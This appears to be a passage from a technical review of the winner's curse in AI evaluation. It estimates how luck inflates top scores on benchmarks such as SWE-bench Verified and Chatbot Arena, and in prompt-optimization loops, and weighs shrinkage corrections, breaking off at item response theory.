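Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on eight configurations of one language model with about seven billion parameters. The configurations differed in temperature, whether the prompt included five worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step.

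Viakhirev and colleagues recorded every configuration's results on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and treated each configuration's accuracy on the full set as its true value. They simulated 20,000 small tests, each using 64 items in total. In the shared design, every configuration attempted all 64 items, while in the split design, each attempted its own 8.

The top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points in the shared design and 18.87 in the split design. Adding the selection loss to each of these gaps gives the overstatement. The table includes three other benchmarks, with all figures in percentage points.

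| Benchmark | Design | Top score minus best true accuracy | Selection loss | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Shared | 3.09 | 0.44 | 3.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | Split | 18.87 | 2.54 | 21.41 |
| GSM8K | Shared | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| GSM8K | Split | 6.87 | 0.45 | 7.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | Shared | 1.75 | 0.42 | 2.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | Split | 8.18 | 0.30 | 8.48 |
| MATH-500 | Shared | 1.19 | 0.92 | 2.11 |
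| MATH-500 | Split | 13.71 | 1.39 | 15.10 |

Splitting the items made the overstatement four to seven times as large on every benchmark. The effect on selection loss was much less consistent, and on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge the loss was slightly smaller in the split design. The configurations' true accuracies on ARC-Challenge differed by only 2.2 points, so even a random choice would have lost little accuracy.

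This comparison favors sharing because the shared design used eight times as many model answers (512 instead of 64). That is fair if items are scarce, but not if the main cost is running the models. Viakhirev and colleagues' figures can be used to separate the effect of sharing items from that of collecting more answers. If the eight configurations had been equally good, the top MMLU-Pro score would have been 5.15 points too high in the shared design and 24.07 in the split design. One configuration's score on 64 items had a standard error of about 6.0 points, so the highest of eight independent scores with that standard error would have been about 8.5 points too high. With the same number of answers, sharing items therefore cuts the overstatement by about 40%, and most of the split design's disadvantage comes from testing each configuration on only eight items.

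Viakhirev and colleagues also proved upper limits that hold for any distribution of errors. Let V be the sum of the M candidates' error variances. The highest of the errors can average at most c√V, where c depends on how the errors are related:

| Errors | c | With eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.66 |
| No negative correlations | (M − 1)/M | 0.88 |
| Any relationship | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.94 |

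The limit for positively correlated errors is higher than the limit for independent ones because it must also cover errors that are uncorrelated but depend on each other in more complicated ways. In real tests with shared items, the overstatement stays well below this limit. For the shared MMLU-Pro test, the limit is 14.9 points, almost three times the actual overstatement of 5.15. Across all 448 test setups, the median overstatement was 75% of the limit with separate items and 37% with shared items. The limits are therefore useful as guarantees but are poor estimates of the overstatement.

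The experiment covers only settings of a single language model and some small image and data classifiers. The errors of unrelated models may be less correlated, in which case sharing test items would help less. The correlation can even be negative, as it was for a pair of classifiers in one of the nine pools of candidates.

### The effective number of candidates

Correlation among candidates reduces the overstatement of the winner's score, as a smaller pool would. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same overstatement. For the eight MMLU-Pro configurations, the overstatement is 5.15 points, or 0.86 standard errors, which is almost exactly what three independent, equally good candidates would produce. The same calculation gives about 2.5 to 3.6 effective candidates for the other three benchmarks.

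Prompts for the same model can be even more alike. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that also uses the effective number to correct winners' scores, examines pools of 105 to 111 prompts for classifying short texts. It estimates that each pool behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. It makes this estimate in two ways, by working backward from the observed overstatement and by calculating the participation ratio, which measures how many separate patterns account for the variation in the scores.

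That range looks too low for at least one task by the definition used here. When the preprint's procedure chose among 100 prompts using 100 items, the winner's score overstated its accuracy by 8.8 points on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent candidates could produce an overstatement of only about 4.7 points. An overstatement of 8.8 points would take about 16 candidates.

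The choice of formula can explain a gap of this size. If 100 equally good prompts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.5²), or 3.9. But the overstatement falls only from 2.51 standard errors to 1.77, which again matches about 16 independent candidates. Estimating the number of independent candidates from the overstatement can also give too low a figure if it uses the common approximation √(2 ln n) for the expected maximum. For 3.5 candidates, the approximation gives 1.58 standard errors, while the correct value is about 0.95. Even 16 is far fewer than 100, so the basic finding still holds.

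In the preprint, prompts written by a language model had an effective number of 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Group size may explain some of this difference. An effective number can't be less than one, so a figure as low as 1.7% requires a group of at least about 59 prompts, and the other two groups must have been smaller.

### Correlated assets

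The measured returns of assets share errors too. A lucky decade for the stock market raises the measured return of almost every stock, and this common luck doesn't affect which stock has the highest return. So an investor who puts everything into the past winner benefits from correlated errors, just as someone choosing a model does.

For an unconstrained optimizer that knows the covariances, the overstatement is N/(gT) whether or not the assets are correlated. If two stocks move closely together, the difference between their estimated returns contains less error, but the optimizer makes a larger bet on that difference, which exactly offsets the reduction in error.

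## How large is the overstatement when AI models and prompts are chosen by score?

Estimates of how much AI scores are overstated range from about a tenth of a percentage point to more than twenty points. The overstatement is usually small on public leaderboards with many tasks, and largest when software tries many versions of a prompt on only a few test items.

### Fourteen public benchmarks

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing each benchmark's tasks and measuring how much luck raised the winner's score each time. Their estimates for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven of the 14 are above one point.

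They also ran a more direct test. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, found the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the half used to select it. Half a benchmark is noisier than the whole, so dividing the gap by √2 gives a rough estimate for the full benchmark. The last column of the table shows the result for eight of the benchmarks.

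| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated overstatement, in points | Held-out estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 5.5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 3.1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 3.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 1.9 |
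| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the held-out figures average 1.7 points and the main estimates average 1.3. The main estimates may therefore be a little low, although dividing by √2 can leave the held-out figures too high when the leaders really differ.

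The number of tasks matters more here than the number of entries. Tau2 Airline has only seven entries but a large overstatement, while AlpacaEval 2 has 208 entries and a small one. The leader's margin over the runner-up matters too. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom both test customer-service agents on 114 tasks, but the Telecom leader came first in 94% of the redraws, so its win probably owes little to luck in the choice of tasks.

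### Records on SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench Verified figures come from a snapshot of the leaderboard on February 27, 2026, with 173 entries that each combine a language model with an agent program. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high, averaging their estimates for first and second place because of the tie. Their estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points. The held-out test suggests about 1.4 points, as does a simulation modeled on this benchmark in which the true scores are known.

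Developers have released stronger models in the nine months since, so 79.2% may not reflect what the best systems score today. Higher scores are also less noisy. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points for a score of 79% and 1.0 points for a score of 95%. The overstatement should therefore shrink as the leaders approach 100%, unless their true scores also move closer together.

An overstatement of 1.12 points is small for a pool of 173 entries. If all the entries were equally good and their errors independent, the overstatement would be about 4.9 points. But most entries are too weak to win by luck, and those near the top share tasks and sometimes a language model, so the effective number of candidates is only slightly more than two.

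Even so, luck of this size is large compared with the usual margin between one record and the next. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, which on a 500-task benchmark means the new leader solved at most four more tasks than the old one.

A small increase can still be real, because luck probably helped the previous record holder too, but it is weak evidence that the new entry is better. Wang's comparisons of model pairs suggest that the standard error of the difference between two entries is about as large as that of a single score, which here is 1.8 points, more than twice the median increase. When Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%.

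These estimates cover only the effect of luck when choosing among the entries on the leaderboard. If a developer tried ten versions of an agent on the same tasks and submitted the best one, the overstatement would be larger, and readers could not tell from the published results.

### Why the effect was small in image classification

Xu and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the overstatement to half a point, and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point. Image classification already had test sets this large in the 2010s. Researchers had compared their models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same 50,000 ImageNet images for years, and many worried that some of the apparent progress wasn't real.

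In theory, reusing a test set is riskier when new candidates depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to climb a competition's leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. If every question has two possible answers, a competitor can submit many sets of random answers and keep those that score above 50%. A majority vote among these sets combines their small, lucky advantages on the test items, so it can score well above 50% even though its true accuracy is still 50%.

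In practice, researchers found much less damage from choosing models by score. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Picking the luckiest model can't explain such large falls. For a model with 76% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 images is 0.19 points, so the best of 100 equally good, independent models would score only about half a point too high.

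The ranking of the models also changed little, and the models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. If they had ranked highest because they overfit the old images, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. A comparison of the two sets of scores showed little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors submitted repeatedly.

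### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Someone improving a prompt may have only a few dozen test items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied what happens when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question," and ran for 20 generations. A generation had three steps:

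1. The model saw its current instruction and four items it had answered wrongly, and wrote four new versions.
2. The software scored each version on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout the loop.
3. The best version replaced the current instruction if it had a higher score.

Hu and Tang also measured the final instruction's accuracy on 600 held-out items. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). The wrongly answered items came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They stated their hypotheses before the first run and ran each loop eight times.

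| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 64 items | Overstatement, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The true gain is the improvement over the first instruction on the held-out items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

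The overstatement fell faster than the standard error. Using 16 times as many items cuts the standard error to a quarter, but the average overstatement fell from 16.7 points to 2.6, less than a sixth. A larger selection set reduces the noise in each score and makes an instruction more likely to win because it is better. The larger set made the scores more accurate on both TREC and Banking77. It also produced much better instructions on TREC, but no better ones on Banking77.

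A loop tests up to 80 rewrites, but many are alike or clearly worse than the current instruction. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, a score on 16 items has a standard error of about 11 points at the accuracy the loops reached. The overstatement of 17.3 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which is what we would expect from choosing the best of about 12 independent, equally good candidates.

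### How the error builds up over a loop

Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on held-out items in a separate set of runs. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. With so many harmful rewrites, one that beats the current instruction on 16 items often does so by luck.

Most of the overstatement appeared early. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten, after allowing for how easy the selection items were for the first instruction. One possible reason for the slowdown is that an instruction with a lucky score is harder to beat on the same items. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this, though the study wasn't designed to isolate the cause. Scores for new versions accepted in the first generation overstated the improvement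 by an average of 9.1 points, compared with 5.2 points for versions that later replaced an already selected instruction.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, its selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its true accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, its selection scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and its true accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so the sizes of these changes are less certain than those from the planned study.

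### GEPA and MIPROv2

Developers also use ready-made software to improve prompts. GEPA has a language model analyze failed answers and write new instructions. MIPROv2 prepares a set of instructions in advance, then searches among them. Both programs choose a prompt by its score on a validation set, which is another name for a selection set.

Hu and Tang ran each program five times per setting. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The table compares gains on the validation set with gains on 600 held-out items. "Strong start" means that GEPA began with the result of one of its own earlier runs.

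| Program and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA with a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA with a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

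GEPA's scores overstated its gains by 19 to 27 points with 16 items, while the error with 256 items was under four points in either direction. Part of the difference comes from the number of candidate instructions. Both versions had the same budget of test answers, so the runs with 16 items could try many more candidates. At the point compared in the first two rows, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256. If the candidates were equally good and independent, this difference alone would make the overstatement about 1.7 times as large, and the noisier scores from using 16 items would multiply it by another factor of four.

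The extra search also explains why GEPA's final prompts were no worse with 16 items than with 256. With 16, its scores were much less accurate, but it had far more instructions to choose from. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions at both sizes, and on TREC the 256-item set doubled its true gain. In some runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original prompt.

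A reported gain can be further off than the final score, because it also depends on the starting score. In an earlier comparison on TREC with 16 items, GEPA's final score was 14.1 points too high, but its reported gain was 19.6 points too high because the starting prompt happened to score about five points too low on the five small validation sets.

In Hu and Tang's tests, a validation score from 16 items could show a large improvement when there was almost none. The tests cover only fairly small models and short tasks, with no coding or agent benchmarks. These results don't show that GEPA's published results are wrong, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test sets.

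### Checkpoints chosen on 36 questions

The same problem affects the choice of checkpoints during training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower.

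On 36 questions, these scores have a standard error of about eight points. The checkpoint got 24 questions right, and a true accuracy of 55.6% would give 20 on average, so the fall on TriviaQA is only four questions. Picking the best of seven equally good checkpoints, and the best of three, would produce falls about as large as these two.

This is one developer's experience, and other differences between the tests may have contributed. In Verma's second set of results, on 500 questions per dataset, the model's overall average is 23.1% instead of 30.8%. That gap is too large to be sampling luck, and Verma has not found the cause. The same version of the model ranked first in both sets, so its ranking is better supported than its score.

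### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a language model d points ahead of its opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead just under 52%.

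*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the Arena let a few companies test several models in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. One company tested 27 private variants before a release. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. An experiment with real models on the Arena also showed that a company could gain from entering several versions, even if they were identical or nearly so.

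The Arena's operators replied that the effect was about ten times smaller. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, they objected that the simulation doesn't use votes or the Bradley–Terry model. It draws scores from a normal distribution and takes the highest, so the result depends entirely on the assumed variance. In their own simulation, based on real Arena data, testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points.

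A rough calculation shows how much of a score can be luck, assuming the new model and its opponents are evenly matched, the opponents' scores are known, and there are no ties.

1. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's win rate is 50/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points.
2. Near an even match, each Arena point changes the win rate by 0.144 percentage points.
3. The standard error of the score is therefore 0.91/0.144, or about 6.3 Arena points.

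The best of 50 identical models would score 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or about 14 points, which is close to the operators' figure. The best of ten would score about 10 points too high.

For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above the average, the standard deviation of the scores would have to be about 65 points. The operators describe the simulation as using 20 variants, which would lower the required standard deviation to about 54. Luck alone could produce a standard deviation of 65 points only if each variant had about 29 votes, but the Arena collects thousands. The 100-point figure therefore makes sense only if the variants really differ in how much voters like them.

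In that case, most of the gain is real. The table shows the results when a company picks the best of ten variants after each has received 3,000 votes, assuming the variants' true scores are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Part of the lead that is luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 20 points | 32 points | 3 points |
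| 65 points | 100 points | 1 point |

Both sides' figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. The operators' 11 points are all overstatement, since choosing among identical models cannot yield a better one. The 100 points come mostly from having ten different models to choose from. The operators argue that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

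This doesn't settle whether the policy was fair. A company that can test ten variants has an advantage over one that can test only one, even if the winning score is accurate. Voters may also prefer a variant for reasons that matter little to someone using it for other work. In response to the criticism, the operators planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release. That would spread the advantage more evenly, but luck would still affect the winning score.

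That luck matters most when a model first appears on the leaderboard. The operators used to announce a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release. If a company picked the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants at that point, the chosen model's score would be about 16 points too high. The error shrinks as people vote on the published model, because the new votes weren't used to choose it. After another 18,000 votes, a tenth of the total would come from the selection stage, and the overstatement would be below two points.

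## Does shrinking benchmark scores toward an average reduce the winner's overstatement?

Shrinkage reduces the overstatement, but how much depends heavily on the average used. In the most direct test, shrinking toward the average of a whole leaderboard removed less than a quarter of the winner's overstatement. Shrinking toward the average of a few rewrites of one instruction removed most of it.

### A test on simulated leaderboards

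Nobody knows the true values of the models on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues tested corrections on simulated leaderboards. They used a statistical model in which an entry's chance of solving a task depends on the entry's ability and the task's difficulty. After fitting it to the SWE-bench Verified results, leaving out 28 tasks that every entry or no entry had solved, they used it to generate 100 artificial sets of results for the same 173 entries on the other 472 tasks. They therefore knew the true value of every simulated entry.

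Their shrinkage method is a form of empirical Bayes. It assumes that the entries' true values follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, and fits that curve to all 173 scores. The shrunken score is (x + a)/(N + a + b), where x is the number of tasks solved out of N, and a and b describe the fitted curve. This is the score an entry would have if it had attempted a + b extra tasks and solved a of them. Since the extra tasks and results are the same for every entry, the ranking and the selection loss stay the same.

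The table compares this method with two bootstraps, which redraw the tasks many times to estimate the effect of luck, and with sample splitting, which chooses a model on half the tasks and checks it on the other half. The root mean squared error measures the typical size of a forecast's error, including both the average error and the variation around it. All figures are in percentage points.

| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Overstatement left | Root mean squared error |
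|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller-sample bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed only about 22% of the overstatement. Sample splitting removed nearly all of it but ranked third on root mean squared error because its correction varied more from one simulated leaderboard to the next.

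On that second measure, empirical Bayes was only 0.20 points behind the best method. Most of the error in a single forecast is luck that none of these methods can predict. The winners' raw errors had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so even subtracting the average error of 1.41 points from every winner's score would have left a root mean squared error of about 1.4. The choice of correction matters more to someone who averages over many winners, because averaging cancels out the luck but not the overstatement.

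Empirical Bayes also subtracted almost the same amount from each of the top five scores, from 0.32 points for first place to 0.28 for fifth. The actual overstatements were 1.41 points for first place and between 0.66 and 0.98 for the others. For second place, where there was less to correct, empirical Bayes's root mean squared error matched that of the smaller-sample bootstrap.

### Why the correction was so small

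This is probably because a distribution fitted to a whole leaderboard is too wide to describe the top entries. Suppose the entries' true values have a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If the leader scores 79% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.82 points, so the shrinkage weight is 225/(225 + 3.3), or about 0.985. Shrinkage then lowers the leader's score by about 1.5% of its 24-point distance from the mean, or about 0.35 points.

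If true values followed a normal distribution with this mean and spread, 0.35 points would be the right correction on average, even for a winner. But the best of 173 such entries would solve about 95% of tasks and lead the second best by about five points, so luck would rarely decide who won. On the real leaderboard, the top seven entries all scored between 76.8% and 79.2%. The many weaker entries widen the fitted distribution, although they have almost no chance of winning.

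Tweedie's formula makes a larger correction where higher scores become rare more quickly. In the example, the density of scores at 79% falls by about 10% with each extra point, which gives the correction of 0.35 points. A correction of 1.41 points would require a fall of about 35% per point. The density may well fall that fast just below the record, because no model has yet done much better, but a smooth curve fitted to all the entries would miss such a sharp drop.

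The simulation also used the same 173 true values every time, so even a correct prior could have left some average error.

Xu and colleagues note that their empirical Bayes method ignores the correlation between models that attempt the same tasks. This omission probably doesn't explain the weak result. Noise that the models share doesn't change how far each score is from the average, so accounting for it would reduce the noise variance in the formula and shrink the leader's score even less.

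Shrinking toward a leaderboard average should work better on small benchmarks. When the noise is small compared with the spread, the correction is nearly proportional to the noise variance, whereas the overstatement among equally good models is proportional to the standard error. With 50 tasks, shrinkage would lower the score of the leader in the example by about 3.1 points, nearly nine times as much as with 500. If an overstatement of 1.41 points rose in proportion to the standard error, it would reach about 4.5 points, and shrinkage would remove roughly two thirds of it. The actual fraction removed would probably be a little lower, because with so few tasks some weaker models could also win by luck.

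### Rewrites of one instruction

Shrinkage did much better in Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops. Each generation has at most four new versions, all closely related, and with scores based on 16 items, the noise is often as large as the real differences between them.

Hu and Tang shrink the winner's advantage over the average of its own generation:

1. They subtract the generation's average measured gain from the winner's. Any error that affects all the versions equally cancels out.
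2. They estimate the remaining noise from the items on which the versions got different results. If u is half the variance, per item, of the difference between two versions, the noise variance with n items is u/n.
3. They subtract u/n from the variance of the measured gains within a generation. What is left is s², an estimate of the variance in the versions' true effects.
4. They multiply the winner's advantage by s²/(s² + u/n).

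The calculation needs no extra testing because the loop already records the result for every item. Steps 2 and 3 pool all the generations so far because four versions are too few to estimate the variance well.

If the standard deviation is 7 points for the versions' true effects and 8 points for the noise, the weight is 49/(49 + 64), or 0.43. In the experiments with 16 items, the winner's true advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. These winners needed far more shrinkage than the leaderboard leader, whose score kept 98.5% of its distance from the average after shrinkage.

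With 16 items, the winners' average measured advantage was 5.0 points too high. After shrinkage, it was within 0.6 points of their average advantage on held-out items. But these loops chose their instructions using 256 items, and Hu and Tang repeated the scoring afterward on random subsets of 16. A loop that had only 16 items throughout would have selected different instructions along the way.

The correction is also much less reliable for a single run than on average. With 16 items, the weight estimated from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across runs. For a winner 10 points ahead of its generation's average, that variation alone would add a typical error of 1.2 to 2.1 points to the forecast.

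Heavy-tailed effects can also make the winner's score shrink too little. A few rewrites were disastrous, and these raise the estimate of s², and so the weight, even if the good versions hardly differ. A formula that assumes normally distributed effects predicted the ratio of true to measured advantage with an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.034 for one that used the actual distribution. Weak entries on a leaderboard probably distort shrinkage in the same way.

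### Shrinkage over a whole loop

A developer usually wants to know how much the final instruction improved on the first, and that improvement depends on every version accepted along the way. Hu and Tang therefore added up the shrunken gains over whole loops and compared the total with the gain on held-out items. The table gives the average error and, after the slash, the root mean squared error, both in percentage points.

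| Selection items | Loop's own report | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 / 15.5 | +0.7 / 10.7 |
| 64 | +6.1 / 9.0 | −0.7 / 7.6 |
| 256 | +1.8 / 4.7 | −1.4 / 5.3 |

With 16 items, shrinkage almost eliminated the average error, but this was partly because errors in different settings cancelled out. In loops that accepted any version with a higher score, the average error after shrinkage ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, depending on the model and task.

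On TREC, shrinkage reduced the measured gains too much, because the first rewrites brought large real gains. On Banking77 and GSM8K, it reduced them too little. Reusing the same items builds up an error in the current instruction's score. That error affects the measured gains of all its rewrites, so comparing the rewrites with one another can't reveal it. With 256 items, there was little overstatement to correct, and shrinkage made the typical forecast slightly worse.

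### Which models belong in the reference group?

These results suggest choosing a reference group whose true values lie close together. The table shows how much this matters for a score of 79% on 500 tasks. In each row, the score is above the reference value by 1.6 standard deviations of the measured scores, as in the leaderboard example, and the errors are independent.

| Spread of true values, in points | Shrinkage weight | Amount subtracted, in points |
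|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 6.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.25 |

The obvious average to shrink toward is that of the leader and its closest competitors, but the result depends on how many competitors are included. For the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified, the James–Stein formula gives a negative weight, so all seven shrink to their average of 77.9%, which lowers the two leaders' scores by 1.3 points. For the top four, the weight is again negative, but the average is about 78.7%, so the leaders' scores fall by only about half a point. Allowing for shared tasks would shrink the leaders somewhat less in both cases.

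A group picked by score includes models partly because they were lucky. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the raw scores of the top five were too high by an average of about one point, so the group's average was also too high to be a good value to shrink toward. Picking by score also makes the models look more alike than they are. It would be better to define the group without using these scores, for example by price or by results on other benchmarks.

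Another option is to shrink toward the average of the model's own family. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that experience with models from the same family or developer can inform the prior. But developers usually release a new model because it is better than the old ones. Suppose a developer's earlier models average 70% with a spread of 4 points, and the new one truly solves 79% of tasks. On a 500-task benchmark, the new model's score gets a weight of 0.83, so the forecast would be about 1.5 points too low on average.

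Mudd and colleagues' adjustable shrinkage could limit this damage, because it can share information within a group, such as a product family, and still shrink an exceptional result less. But an AI model's exceptional score may reflect either a real advance or luck.

A company could allow for progress over time by predicting each model's score from its release date, perhaps along with its size or its developer's record, and shrinking toward that prediction. Li and Ignatiadis show that if the prediction's correlation with the true values is r, the variance left to explain is 1 − r² times the original variance. Starting from a spread of 15 points, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 6.5 points and one of 0.98 leaves 3. The prediction therefore has to be very accurate before it changes the leader's score much. A trend fitted to past record scores would also be too high, because winning scores tend to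 be overstated.

Even a good reference value doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the winner. Li and Ignatiadis choose the amount of shrinkage to minimize the squared error averaged over all the estimated quantities. As with the James–Stein guarantee, the average error can be low even if the error for the winner is large.

### Hierarchical models of benchmark scores

Several research groups proposed more elaborate forms of shrinkage for AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026. Most of their evidence concerns the stability of estimates and the width of error bars, and it doesn't show how well the methods would correct a winner's score.

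HiBayES uses hierarchical statistical models, which estimate individual and group-level results at the same time. An AI model's score on one reasoning benchmark can then inform the estimate of its score on another. This "partial pooling" is shrinkage whose amount is estimated from the data, and it has the largest effect where there are few items.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analyze Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning were close to the raw scores, as expected with so much data. The overall score changed more. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain estimates. The example has only one model, so there is no winner's overstatement to reduce.

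Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, since it estimates everything at once. But the winner's score needs no correction only if the hierarchical model includes all the candidates and its assumed distribution fits the top of the pool. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the empirical Bayes method included all the candidates, and it probably failed because its assumed distribution fit poorly at the top.

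Other studies pool different things:

- *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with bootstraps and simple confidence intervals. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that allowed for grouping.
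- *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three simulated tasks, one of which has few questions. The bootstrap missed a real difference between the models, and a hierarchical model reduced the influence of the small task. This tests a comparison between two given models, which is easier than correcting the best of many.
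- *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar test questions and assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question in a group. It pools over questions within one dataset, so it doesn't shrink a model's score toward those of its competitors.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) comes closer to the problem of choosing a winner. It fits one hierarchical model to nine agent benchmarks and separates a model's lasting advantage from effects specific to one benchmark or to the program that runs the agent. A model that led one benchmark by luck would probably do less well on the others, so its estimated advantage would fall. But the estimate would also fall for a model that really was unusually good at one kind of task, which would mislead a buyer who needs that kind of task done. The paper also warns that if two groups of results share no models or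 agent programs, the prior can still produce a comparison between them that the data can't support.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they answered correctly as well as how many. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ gets an item right is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

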